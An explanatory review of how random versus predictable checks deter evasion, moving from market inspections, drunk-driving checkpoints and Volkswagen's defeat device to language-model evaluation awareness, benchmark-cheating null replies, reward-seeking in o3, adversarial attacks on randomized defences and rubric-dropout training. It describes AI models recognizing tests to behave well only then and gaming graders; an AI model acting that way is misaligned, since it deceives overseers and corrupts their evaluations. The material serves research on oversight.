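For example, let v = 10, Ω = 60 and c = 1. Suppose the vendor at first expects a visit one day in ten, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten days of experience. Selling openly is then worth 10 − 6 = 4, and the vendor sells openly. If five visits follow in the next ten days, the vendor's estimate rises to (1 + 5)/(10 + 10), or 30 per cent. Selling openly is now worth −8. If hiding works only 10 per cent of the time at this stage, selling defensively is worth −7.2, so the vendor stops selling hake.

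By day 20 there have been eleven visits, and the estimate has risen to 40 per cent. But if the vendor has learned enough to survive 70 per cent of inspections, selling defensively is worth 10 − 24 × 0.3 − 1 = 1.8, so the vendor starts selling again despite expecting more inspections than before.

With fewer visits, the vendor would take longer to stop selling and to start again. After two visits in the first ten days, selling openly would still be worth 1. After five visits in twenty days, the estimate would be 20 per cent and hiding would still work only 10 per cent of the time, so the vendor would not sell.

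Frequent inspections therefore do better at first, worse for a while, and better again in the long run, because the vendor runs out of new tricks to learn but still faces a higher risk of a visit. In one of the paper's simulations, frequent inspections did worse only between about the 12th and the 24th period. A month-long ban might fall largely within such a window, but a permanent rule would not. An overseer might also avoid the problem by changing what inspectors look for, so that a vendor's lessons from one visit are less useful at the next.

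Some of the daily data fit this account. Defensive selling was rare at the start of September. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding or "freezing" it, and after a fourth visit almost all were. The share rose partly because stalls that had been selling hake openly stopped selling it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also did not specify their tests of the learning model before they saw the data.

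Under a predictable schedule, vendors only have to learn where and when they can sell safely. They sold more hake in the markets and on the weekdays where they had not met an inspector, and were less likely to hide it there. Among vendors who had received the same number of visits, those who had met inspectors in several markets on different days cut their sales in the second half of the month by 9 points more than those who had met them in only one market on one day. The fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit, so this last comparison is not randomized.

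Unpredictable visits stop vendors from moving sales to a safe day or place, but they don't make hake harder to hide. To stop sales of "frozen" hake, inspectors would have to treat it as the ban required.

The model also implies that predictable inspections are sometimes better. If there are too few inspectors to deter vendors in every market, concentrating them in one market at least stops sales there. Lazear made a similar argument about police on a long road.

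### Drunk-driving checkpoints in India

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan also learned to avoid predictable checks. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state police on a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011. There had been almost no enforcement before. Even during the study, surveyors in areas without the campaign saw police checking for drunk drivers on only seven of 925 nights.

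The chief of each police station named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers assigned 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the best place on the same day of the week, and 72 to rotate among all three places on random days. Another 76 stations had no campaign. Checkpoints took place in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months.

Over the campaign and the 90 days after it, rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35 per cent. Night-time deaths fell by 36 per cent, though this estimate is less certain (p < 0.08). Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two policies was significant for accidents but not for deaths. (J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a research centre's summary of an earlier analysis, puts the reductions from rotating checkpoints at 29 and 30 per cent.)

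Many drunk drivers probably avoided the fixed checkpoints by taking another road. At stations with fixed checkpoints, each additional check per week reduced the number of drunk drivers caught by about 0.5 a night, compared with an average of about 1.3. At stations with rotating checkpoints, extra checks made almost no difference to the number caught. If drivers near the fixed checkpoints had stopped drinking instead, accidents should have fallen there too.

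Rotation made checkpoints harder to predict and also put them on two more roads. A station that announced a regular timetable covering all three roads might have had some of the same effect. The Chilean experiment isolates unpredictability better, since both groups of circuits had the same number of visits and differed only in schedule.

The experiments also differ in what people can learn from a check. A vendor can learn to hide fish from an inspector, but a drunk driver who has to blow into a breathalyser can do little to seem sober. Drivers who met the police therefore learned where and how often they might be caught, but not how to pass the test. Accidents fell more around police stations that ran checkpoints more often, although the estimates are too noisy to support much of a conclusion about the pattern. This fits the idea that extra checks backfire only when they help people learn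 to evade them, but comparing two very different experiments can't confirm it.

### Avoiding roads that nobody checks

The Indian study also has some evidence that people change their behaviour where there are no checks, as the developer does in Truong and colleagues' model. After the campaign, the researchers had police hold one last checkpoint at the second-best place in each area. Stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked there, but if their last regular checkpoint had been very recent, they caught about 1.3 fewer drunk drivers than stations with no campaign, which caught just under 2 on average. The effect disappeared after about 39 days. Drivers who had met the police on one road seem to have suspected that the police might be on another.

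Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of these beliefs in which each driver chooses every night between three roads and staying at home, and learns about a road only by using it. The estimates suggest that drivers initially expected a checkpoint on 14.5 per cent of nights on the main road during a crackdown, 11.9 per cent on the second and 6.2 per cent on the third. They held their belief about the second road fairly firmly, so they stayed away and never found out that it was safe. They had almost no confidence in their belief about the third, and in the model, drivers near fixed checkpoints soon tried that road, met no police and went back to driving drunk there. Some of these estimates are very imprecise, including how firmly drivers held their belief about the second road.

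A false belief about where the checks are can therefore last as long as testing it seems too risky. Drivers can test theirs by taking a road once. A language-model developer learns about an evaluator's list, without risk, whenever the evaluator publishes the items it drew, so the developer's false beliefs may not last as long.

Banerjee and colleagues also used the model to find the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints over up to 120 days. Given drivers' initial beliefs, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days and put only 40 per cent of them on the main road, because drivers had to learn that the police might be on any of the three roads. The model predicts that this plan would cut drunk driving by 67 per cent, or by 72 per cent if the police also announced the start of the campaign but not the checkpoints' locations.

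The best plan is very different if drivers already know from long experience how often the police check each road and how long campaigns last. The police would then hold all 20 checkpoints within 20 days and put 90 per cent of them on the main road, which the model predicts would cut drunk driving by 97 per cent. The other two roads still need the remaining 10 per cent, because drivers would switch to them at once if they knew the police never checked there.

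## Single strategies that pass every possible check

If drunk drivers in Rajasthan had found a pill that fooled the breathalyser, rotating the checkpoints would have stopped working, because the pill would have worked equally well on all three roads. Agents facing other kinds of checks sometimes find a single strategy that passes all of them, and faking a long list of possible checks is then no harder than faking a short one.

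### Independent checks and shared blind spots

It is tempting to treat every extra check as a fresh chance to catch a false claim. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, does this for AI assistants that keep a memory and work for the same person for weeks. The overseer reviews an assistant's claims of success through K channels, and channel k catches a false claim with probability sₖ. If the channels err independently, the probability that all of them miss a false claim is

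(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K).

Su concludes that the rate of gaming can't exceed this product, provided that getting caught costs the agent at least as much as the lie would have gained. Five independent channels that each catch half of all false claims would together miss about 3 per cent, and ten would miss about 0.1 per cent. (Strictly, the product is the share of false claims that get through. If nine claims in ten were false, about 22 per cent of the claims that passed all five channels would still be false.)

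Now suppose the same half of all false claims gets past all five channels. Together the channels miss that half, so using five is no better than using one.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses the cases between these extremes. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, so it passes k checks in a row with probability αᵏ. If α is 0.3 for every wrong answer, five checks accept 0.24 per cent of them. If α averages 0.3 but varies between answers, more get through, because the few with α close to 1 keep passing. In one of the paper's examples, half of the original answers are wrong, each check accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers on average, and two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share expected if the checks were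 independent. After ten checks, 1.8 per cent are wrong, about 3,000 times the expected share.

Later checks add less because earlier ones have already removed the errors that are easy to spot. If some errors pass every check, adding more checks can only help up to a point. Suppose half of the original answers are wrong and a tenth of the wrong ones pass every check. Then at least 9 per cent of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many checks of this kind the overseer adds.

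Han also proves that extra checks can eventually do harm if honest work sometimes fails them. Suppose each check rejects a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, while 5 per cent of wrong answers always pass and the rest pass each check 30 per cent of the time. If half of the original answers are wrong, about 92 per cent of those that pass five checks are correct. But after thirty checks, only 4 per cent of the correct answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones have passed, so most of the accepted answers are wrong.

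These calculations apply to errors that nobody selected for their ability to pass. An agent that wants to pass can search for false claims that the checks miss. Suppose there are five checks, and each always misses the same random half of all false claims, chosen independently of the other checks. About one false claim in 32 then fools all five. If the agent can try out claims without being penalized, it needs about 32 attempts to find one, and it can then use that claim whichever check the overseer draws. It would need about two attempts if all five checks missed the same half, and about a million if there were twenty independent checks.

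Independence therefore raises F(S), the effort needed to fake the whole list, but a strong optimizer may still be able to fake it. Training a language model involves an enormous number of attempts and reinforces whichever answers score well.

### Recognizing a check

One way to pass every check is to recognize when a check is under way and behave well only then. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to do this. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect emissions tests. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

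Choosing cars or test dates at random would not have exposed the software, because it was in every affected car and responded to the test conditions. The evidence came instead from researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times.

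Random dates can help when the date is the only clue that a check is happening. Many American air-quality monitors measured fine particles only one day in six, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days in the same places. Particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, and the gap was larger in areas at risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, which suggests they helped to coordinate the reductions. An unpredictable schedule would have made the reductions harder to time, since a factory can't tell from its own surroundings whether a monitor across town is running.

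A test of a language model is more like Volkswagen's laboratory, because the model can look for signs of a test in the text it receives. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could do this. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including coding sessions and ordinary chats. They asked each model up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random transcript of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like 89 per cent of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families. Anthropic's models, for example, went from 0.76 to 0.88 and then 0.89.

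Some apparent recognition depends on who wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared on this point rated conversations with one Claude model as most like real use, and that the writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. They partly corrected for this. They also tested only whether models can recognize real use when asked directly, which doesn't show that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

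Other research suggests that some models do both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite several experiments in which changing models' internal signals associated with test awareness changed their behaviour on safety tests. Models may suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's work, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested it privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

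An agent that fakes compliance by recognizing tests takes a risk if its recognition is imperfect. If it recognizes each test 95 per cent of the time, independently, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of recognizing all of twenty tests. It can reduce the risk by behaving well whenever it is in doubt. Suppose its suspicion scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width. With a recognition score of 0.89, it could behave well in 99 per cent of tests and still misbehave in about 28 per cent of real use. With a score of 0.76, it could misbehave in only about 9 per cent of real use while still behaving well in 99 per cent of tests. Making tests look more like real use therefore helps even if models can still recognize most of them.

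### A weakness that every grader shares

An agent doesn't need to recognize a test if the same trick fools whoever marks it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues studied public rankings in which one language model judges other models' answers. They submitted a "null model" that gave the same reply to every question. The reply contained no useful answer, but they had designed it to mislead the judge. It achieved an adjusted win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions. They designed the reply without using the benchmark's questions, so keeping those questions secret or drawing them at random would not have stopped it.

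Several different judges can be easier to fool than an overseer might hope. Han cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Language models tend to learn from similar text, which may be why they make similar mistakes. A model that checks its own work has an even more direct reason to miss the mistakes in it. Han also cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 per cent of their own errors, even though they could catch the same errors when somebody else presented them.

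Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computing power between producing answers and checking them, models repeated verdicts on one answer as anything from independent to identical. With enough repetitions, a majority vote gives whichever verdict the judge is more likely to reach on that answer. Suppose 60 per cent of wrong answers each fool a judge 55 per cent of the time, and the rest never do. A single verdict accepts 33 per cent of wrong answers on average, but a majority vote over very many verdicts accepts the whole first group, or 60 per cent.

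Han therefore recommends checks that draw on different evidence, such as running a program as well as asking a model to read it. Suppose an overseer has five checks that a trick always fools, and a sixth, unrelated check that catches the trick half of the time. Running all six catches the trick half of the time, but running one chosen with equal probability catches it only about 8 per cent of the time. As with checks that are harder to fake, the overseer should draw the useful one more often, but a flaw shared by several checks is hard to notice when they all agree.

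### Learning to please whichever grader is present

A model can also learn to work out what its current grader rewards and then do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is more flexible than a fixed trick because the model can adapt to a grader it has never encountered. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and an honest model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

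Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They instilled these beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test.

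Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a version of o3 from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so beliefs about the grader had a smaller effect on behaviour.

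Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style. They taught models that the grader and another authority preferred different styles, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured whose preference the models followed across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more often, although the trend varied between tasks. When neither authority was a grader, the results changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

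The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so both results can be right, but they show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking that this method can detect.

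The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied tasks, so that pursuing that goal no longer scores well. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would work on a competent reward-seeker, because it would score well on the new tasks too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, so variety could even favour it.

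Training reinforces a narrow trick only in the environment where it works, but it reinforces a general strategy, such as pleasing the grader, in every environment. Suppose a narrow trick becomes twice as common with every 100 rounds of training in its own environment, and pleasing the grader becomes twice as common with every 100 rounds in any environment. Suppose also that pleasing the grader starts out 500 times rarer than any one trick. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, both strategies have doubled ten times, so pleasing the grader is still 500 times rarer. If the developer instead spreads the 1,000 rounds evenly over ten environments, each trick doubles once while pleasing the grader doubles ten times, which is enough for it to catch up.

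*Physics of RL*, a post about a similar toy model, reports that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. One commenter noted that this depends on how well reward-seeking carries over between environments compared with how quickly a model can learn each local skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

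Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, and variety favours reward-seeking over it only if the reward-seeker scores higher. If graders judge 95 per cent of tasks correctly and reward the wrong thing in the rest, a reward-seeker that spots every mistake can get full marks on every task, while an honest model loses marks on 5 per cent of them. Even without a scoring advantage, reward-seeking might spread alongside something useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a small simulated model traits that are correlated with good actions but don't affect the reward, and finds that training makes those traits more common. If models that think about their graders also tend to work more carefully, training could reinforce both habits.

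Choosing the grader at random reduces the advantage of reward-seeking if graders make different mistakes and the model can't tell which one it will face. Suppose there are ten graders, each with one odd preference that the other nine penalize. Catering to any one preference would raise the model's score one time in ten and lower it nine times in ten, so the model does better to give the answer that most graders reward. The advantage remains if the graders share a mistake or the task reveals which grader will mark it.

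A reward-seeker may therefore do real work when its graders are good, but it may not if it believes that nobody will grade the work or that the grader can't see what matters.

### Random defences against altered images

Image classifiers, programs that assign pictures to categories such as "cat" or "bus", provide the clearest test of whether randomness can withstand a strong optimizer. By 2014 researchers had found that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Several groups then added randomness to classifiers, hoping that an attacker who couldn't predict exactly how a classifier would process a picture couldn't prepare a change that would fool it.

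One such defence, by Cihang Xie and colleagues, resized each picture slightly and added a border of random width on each side, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and border. It did well in the designers' own tests, including one where the attacker prepared a picture against a small, fixed set of combinations. The attacker's changes to the picture often failed when the defence drew a combination outside that set.

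Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), instead looked for changes that worked best on average over all the random combinations. That average stays the same from one random draw to the next, as it does under any random scoring rule, so an attacker can optimise against it. Their altered pictures reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. For an attacker using this method, the 12,528 combinations were little harder to beat than a single one would have been. They also reduced the accuracy of another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, to zero.

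Later defences used larger and more varied random changes, which made the search harder but did not stop it. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) built the strongest such defence they could. The commonly used averaging attack reduced its accuracy by only 19 per cent, but a better attack they developed reduced it by 83 per cent. An overseer who tried only the first attack would have thought the defence fairly secure.

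In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao and colleagues give one reason why randomly resizing or cropping a picture is a weak defence against attacks on a classifier. A useful classifier must recognize a cat despite these changes, so its designers train it to ignore them. But the better it ignores them, the less they disturb an attack. Checks on people and language models can have the same problem. They all have to pass honest work, and the features that make them all pass it may also make them all pass a good imitation.

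Unlike most agents, these attackers could inspect the classifier, calculate how each small change would affect its answer, and try as many times as they liked without penalty. A hospital facing an inspector can do none of this. A language model in training usually can't inspect its grader either, but it gets a very large number of scored attempts.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on secrecy

Randomized smoothing is the best reply to these failures, because it uses randomness and comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and chooses the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the right answer, where p is more than half, then no change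 to the picture smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and 90 per cent of noisy copies get the right answer, R is about 0.64. The guarantee works because noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so the share of right answers can't change quickly as an attacker alters the original. With a change of size 0.3, even an attacker who knows the classifier, the noise and the proof can't reduce the share from 90 per cent to below about 75 per cent, which is still a majority.

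The guarantee covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the right answer for 49 per cent of pictures against changes smaller than 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). But a change of 0.5 spread evenly over a typical picture alters each pixel value by only about a third of a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

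Smoothing also doesn't save work the way a random check does. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to calculate their guarantees, because the method needs a reliable estimate of the average answer. That average is public and fixed, as it was for the defences that failed, but here the proof limits how much an attacker can move it.

A language model can rewrite its whole answer to get a better score, so a guarantee against small changes protects very little. For similar protection, an overseer would need to prove that no answer can raise the average score by much without real work behind it. For most tasks, people can't define "real work" precisely enough to begin such a proof.

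### When honest work gets easier too

A more capable agent is better at faking, but it is usually better at the real work too. For a calculator, faking arithmetic would be no easier than computing the right answer. A programmer who can fix a bug in five minutes has little reason to spend ten minutes disguising it.

Whether C ≤ F(S) holds therefore depends on the ratio of the two costs. Suppose complying costs 20 and faking the whole list costs 30. If an agent becomes twice as efficient at both, the costs fall to 10 and 15, and it still complies. If it becomes twice as efficient at complying but four times as efficient at faking, the costs fall to 10 and 7.5, and it fakes. When complying costs less, a smaller penalty is also enough to stop the agent from doing nothing.

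The evidence on which cost falls faster is mixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different abilities on flawed rewards in simulated settings such as traffic control. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but did worse at the real goal. Han cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that stronger language models make errors that are harder to detect.

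Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment, though not as well as Anthropic's more capable recent models. We would expect this if honest behaviour were getting easier for stronger models. But Sonnet 5 also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, so some of the improvement could come from recognizing the tests.

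Scale can favour either strategy. Suppose real work takes 20 units of effort per task, while a trick that fools every grader takes 500 to develop and 1 per use. The trick takes less total effort from the 27th task onwards, and a model may handle millions of tasks. But a model can also learn a real skill once and use it many times. If learning to do the work properly takes 600 units and reduces the effort per task to 0.5, honest work takes less total effort than the trick after 200 tasks. Overseers can favour honest work by making the skill easier to learn, with better examples or clearer instructions, as well as by making the trick harder to use.

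Overseers also tend to give better agents harder work. A model that can easily write a short function soon gets a whole program to write, so complying still takes a lot of effort on the tasks people care about most. Those tasks are often the hardest to grade, and exploiting a grader's weakness may take no more effort on a hard task than on an easy one.

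## Random scoring criteria in language-model training

The most direct experiments with random checks in language-model training use rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria for answers to one question, and developers can easily vary which criteria count. For a question about a common elbow injury in children, it might include "gives the usual age range" and "is well organized". A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

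### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion k has a weight wₖ. The judge's verdict sₖ is 1 if it thinks the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …).

In a typical training step, the model writes several answers to the same question without seeing the rubric, and the judge scores them all. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

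If four answers score 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Scores of 0.69, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.71 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If all four answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

Reward hacking can occur when the judge marks criteria as met that aren't, or when the rubric omits something important. Tricks of form are a particular problem because they work on many questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that when a grader favoured long answers, models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. But when a judge wrongly accepted a particular factual answer, the model memorized it for that question, and the error barely affected its answers to other questions.

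*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes reward hacking as over-fitting to one brittle version of the rubric. If that is right, changing the rubric during training might reduce reward hacking.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise an answer could win by being scored on easier ones. At least three criteria always remain. The judge still grades the full rubric in a single pass, so the method doesn't reduce the amount of grading.

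They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with 16 answers per question. The rubrics had nearly 30 criteria on average, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on new questions with different rubrics: 1,000 medical questions from HealthBench-Hard, with rubrics written by doctors, and 368 science questions from ResearchQA. Both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to these questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, and its scores never affected training.

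Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model at first improved according to both judges. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600.

Dropout reduced this decline. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent:

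| Test | Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Eleven of the twelve dropout runs in the table beat the run without dropout, and the other tied. The share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected also fell in every setting. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's share on the science questions fell from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent when half the criteria were dropped. Scores on the training questions stayed about the same.

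The size of the effect is much less certain, because almost every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent without dropout, so they differed from each other by as much as the biggest medical gain in the table. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are about twice as large and harder to attribute to chance variation between runs.

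Most of the decline also remained. On the science questions, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could identify the peak would do better to stop there than to keep training with dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has only the cheap judge, whose scores keep rising after quality starts to fall.

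Extending the largest model's runs to two full passes through the data didn't close the gap, which suggests that dropout does more than delay the decline by a few hundred steps.

### Why it might help when the average score doesn't change

If all criteria have equal weight, dropping a fixed number at random leaves every answer's expected score unchanged, so it wouldn't affect an agent that only maximized that score. The model also isn't given the rubric, so dropping criteria can't work by making the scored ones harder to predict. Any benefit must come from how training uses the scores to update the model.

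Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout adds noise where an answer's advantage depends on one criterion. Before the division by the standard deviation, if each criterion is dropped with probability f, the variance that dropout adds to an answer's advantage is

f(1 − f)(w₁²δ₁² + w₂²δ₂² + …),

where δₖ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. Suppose one answer gains 10 points from a single heavily weighted criterion, and another gains 1 point on each of ten criteria. With f = 0.5, both gain 5 points on average, but the first gets either 10 or nothing while the second usually gets between 3 and 7. If noise slows learning, the model will be slower to learn the first answer's advantage.

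This explanation is weaker when the trick works on many questions. Dropout draws criteria separately for each question, so a template that satisfies "well organized" on 100 questions will usually earn that credit on between 40 and 60 of them. The noise therefore largely averages out for the generic tricks that dropout is supposed to discourage. It averages out less for a criterion that applies to only one question, which the developer may want the model to learn to meet.

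Noise in the grading doesn't reliably improve training either. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain the decisions of access rules, using cases where the facts that determined each decision could be calculated exactly. Random errors in the grader diluted what the model learned. When the grader instead ignored irrelevant reasons, the model hacked it by padding its explanations, and the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Unlike dropout, which affects only which verdicts count, the random errors affected the verdicts themselves.

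The division by the group's standard deviation may matter more. Suppose half the answers are well organized and the answers are otherwise identical. With the full rubric, the organized answers have an advantage of 1. If dropout removes that criterion half the time, the scores in those draws are all equal and the model learns nothing from them, so the average advantage falls to 0.5. Suppose instead that half the answers are better than the rest on ten criteria. Almost every draw keeps some of the ten, and dividing by the standard deviation then brings the better answers' advantage back to 1. Dropout therefore halves the push towards the single criterion but barely weakens the push towards broad improvement, even though every answer's expected score is unchanged.

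A trick can still get full credit if several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three criteria all ask for clear organization, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the later of two runs of each method, and averaging both pairs of runs reduces it to about 0.9 points.

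A third possibility is that dropout puts less weight on generic criteria. In the largest model, the gains did come mainly from more substantial criteria. At step 600, with half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge accepted 55.9 per cent of the science criteria that asked for comparisons, up from 41.9 per cent. On the medical questions, attention to context rose from 31.3 to 44.0 per cent, while communication rose only from 35.4 to 35.9. But ordinary dropout removes specific criteria as often as generic ones, so it doesn't directly change their relative weight, and these results don't show why the answers improved.

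The other experiments don't settle the question. The formula for the added noise gives nearly the same variance at dropout rates of 40, 50 and 60 per cent, but the largest medical model scored 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7 per cent at those rates. At 60 per cent it did slightly worse than without dropout, which Yang and colleagues think happened because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. A method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, scored 27.0 per cent. That score fits the idea that concentrating on a few criteria encourages hacking, but all these differences are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

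Block Dropout's results best fit the explanation based on the division, though only weakly. Yang and colleagues treat the noise explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism. An experiment could separate the effect of noise from that of the division with fairly little extra compute, since the judge already grades every criterion. A developer could calculate each answer's advantage under thousands of possible draws and train on the average, which would remove almost all the noise from the draw while keeping the effect of the division. If this worked as well as dropout, the benefit would not depend on randomness.

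### Flaws in the judge

A model can sometimes exploit the same weakness in a judge on every criterion, as when a single useless reply won on AlpacaEval 2.0. Randomly dropping some criteria then gives the model no reason to stop.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws of this kind by adding 0.5 to a judge's ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, a blessing, and self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones at the beginning of training.

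Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues didn't test dropout. It could not have removed the bonus, because the bonus was outside the criteria and would have stayed at 0.5 in every draw.

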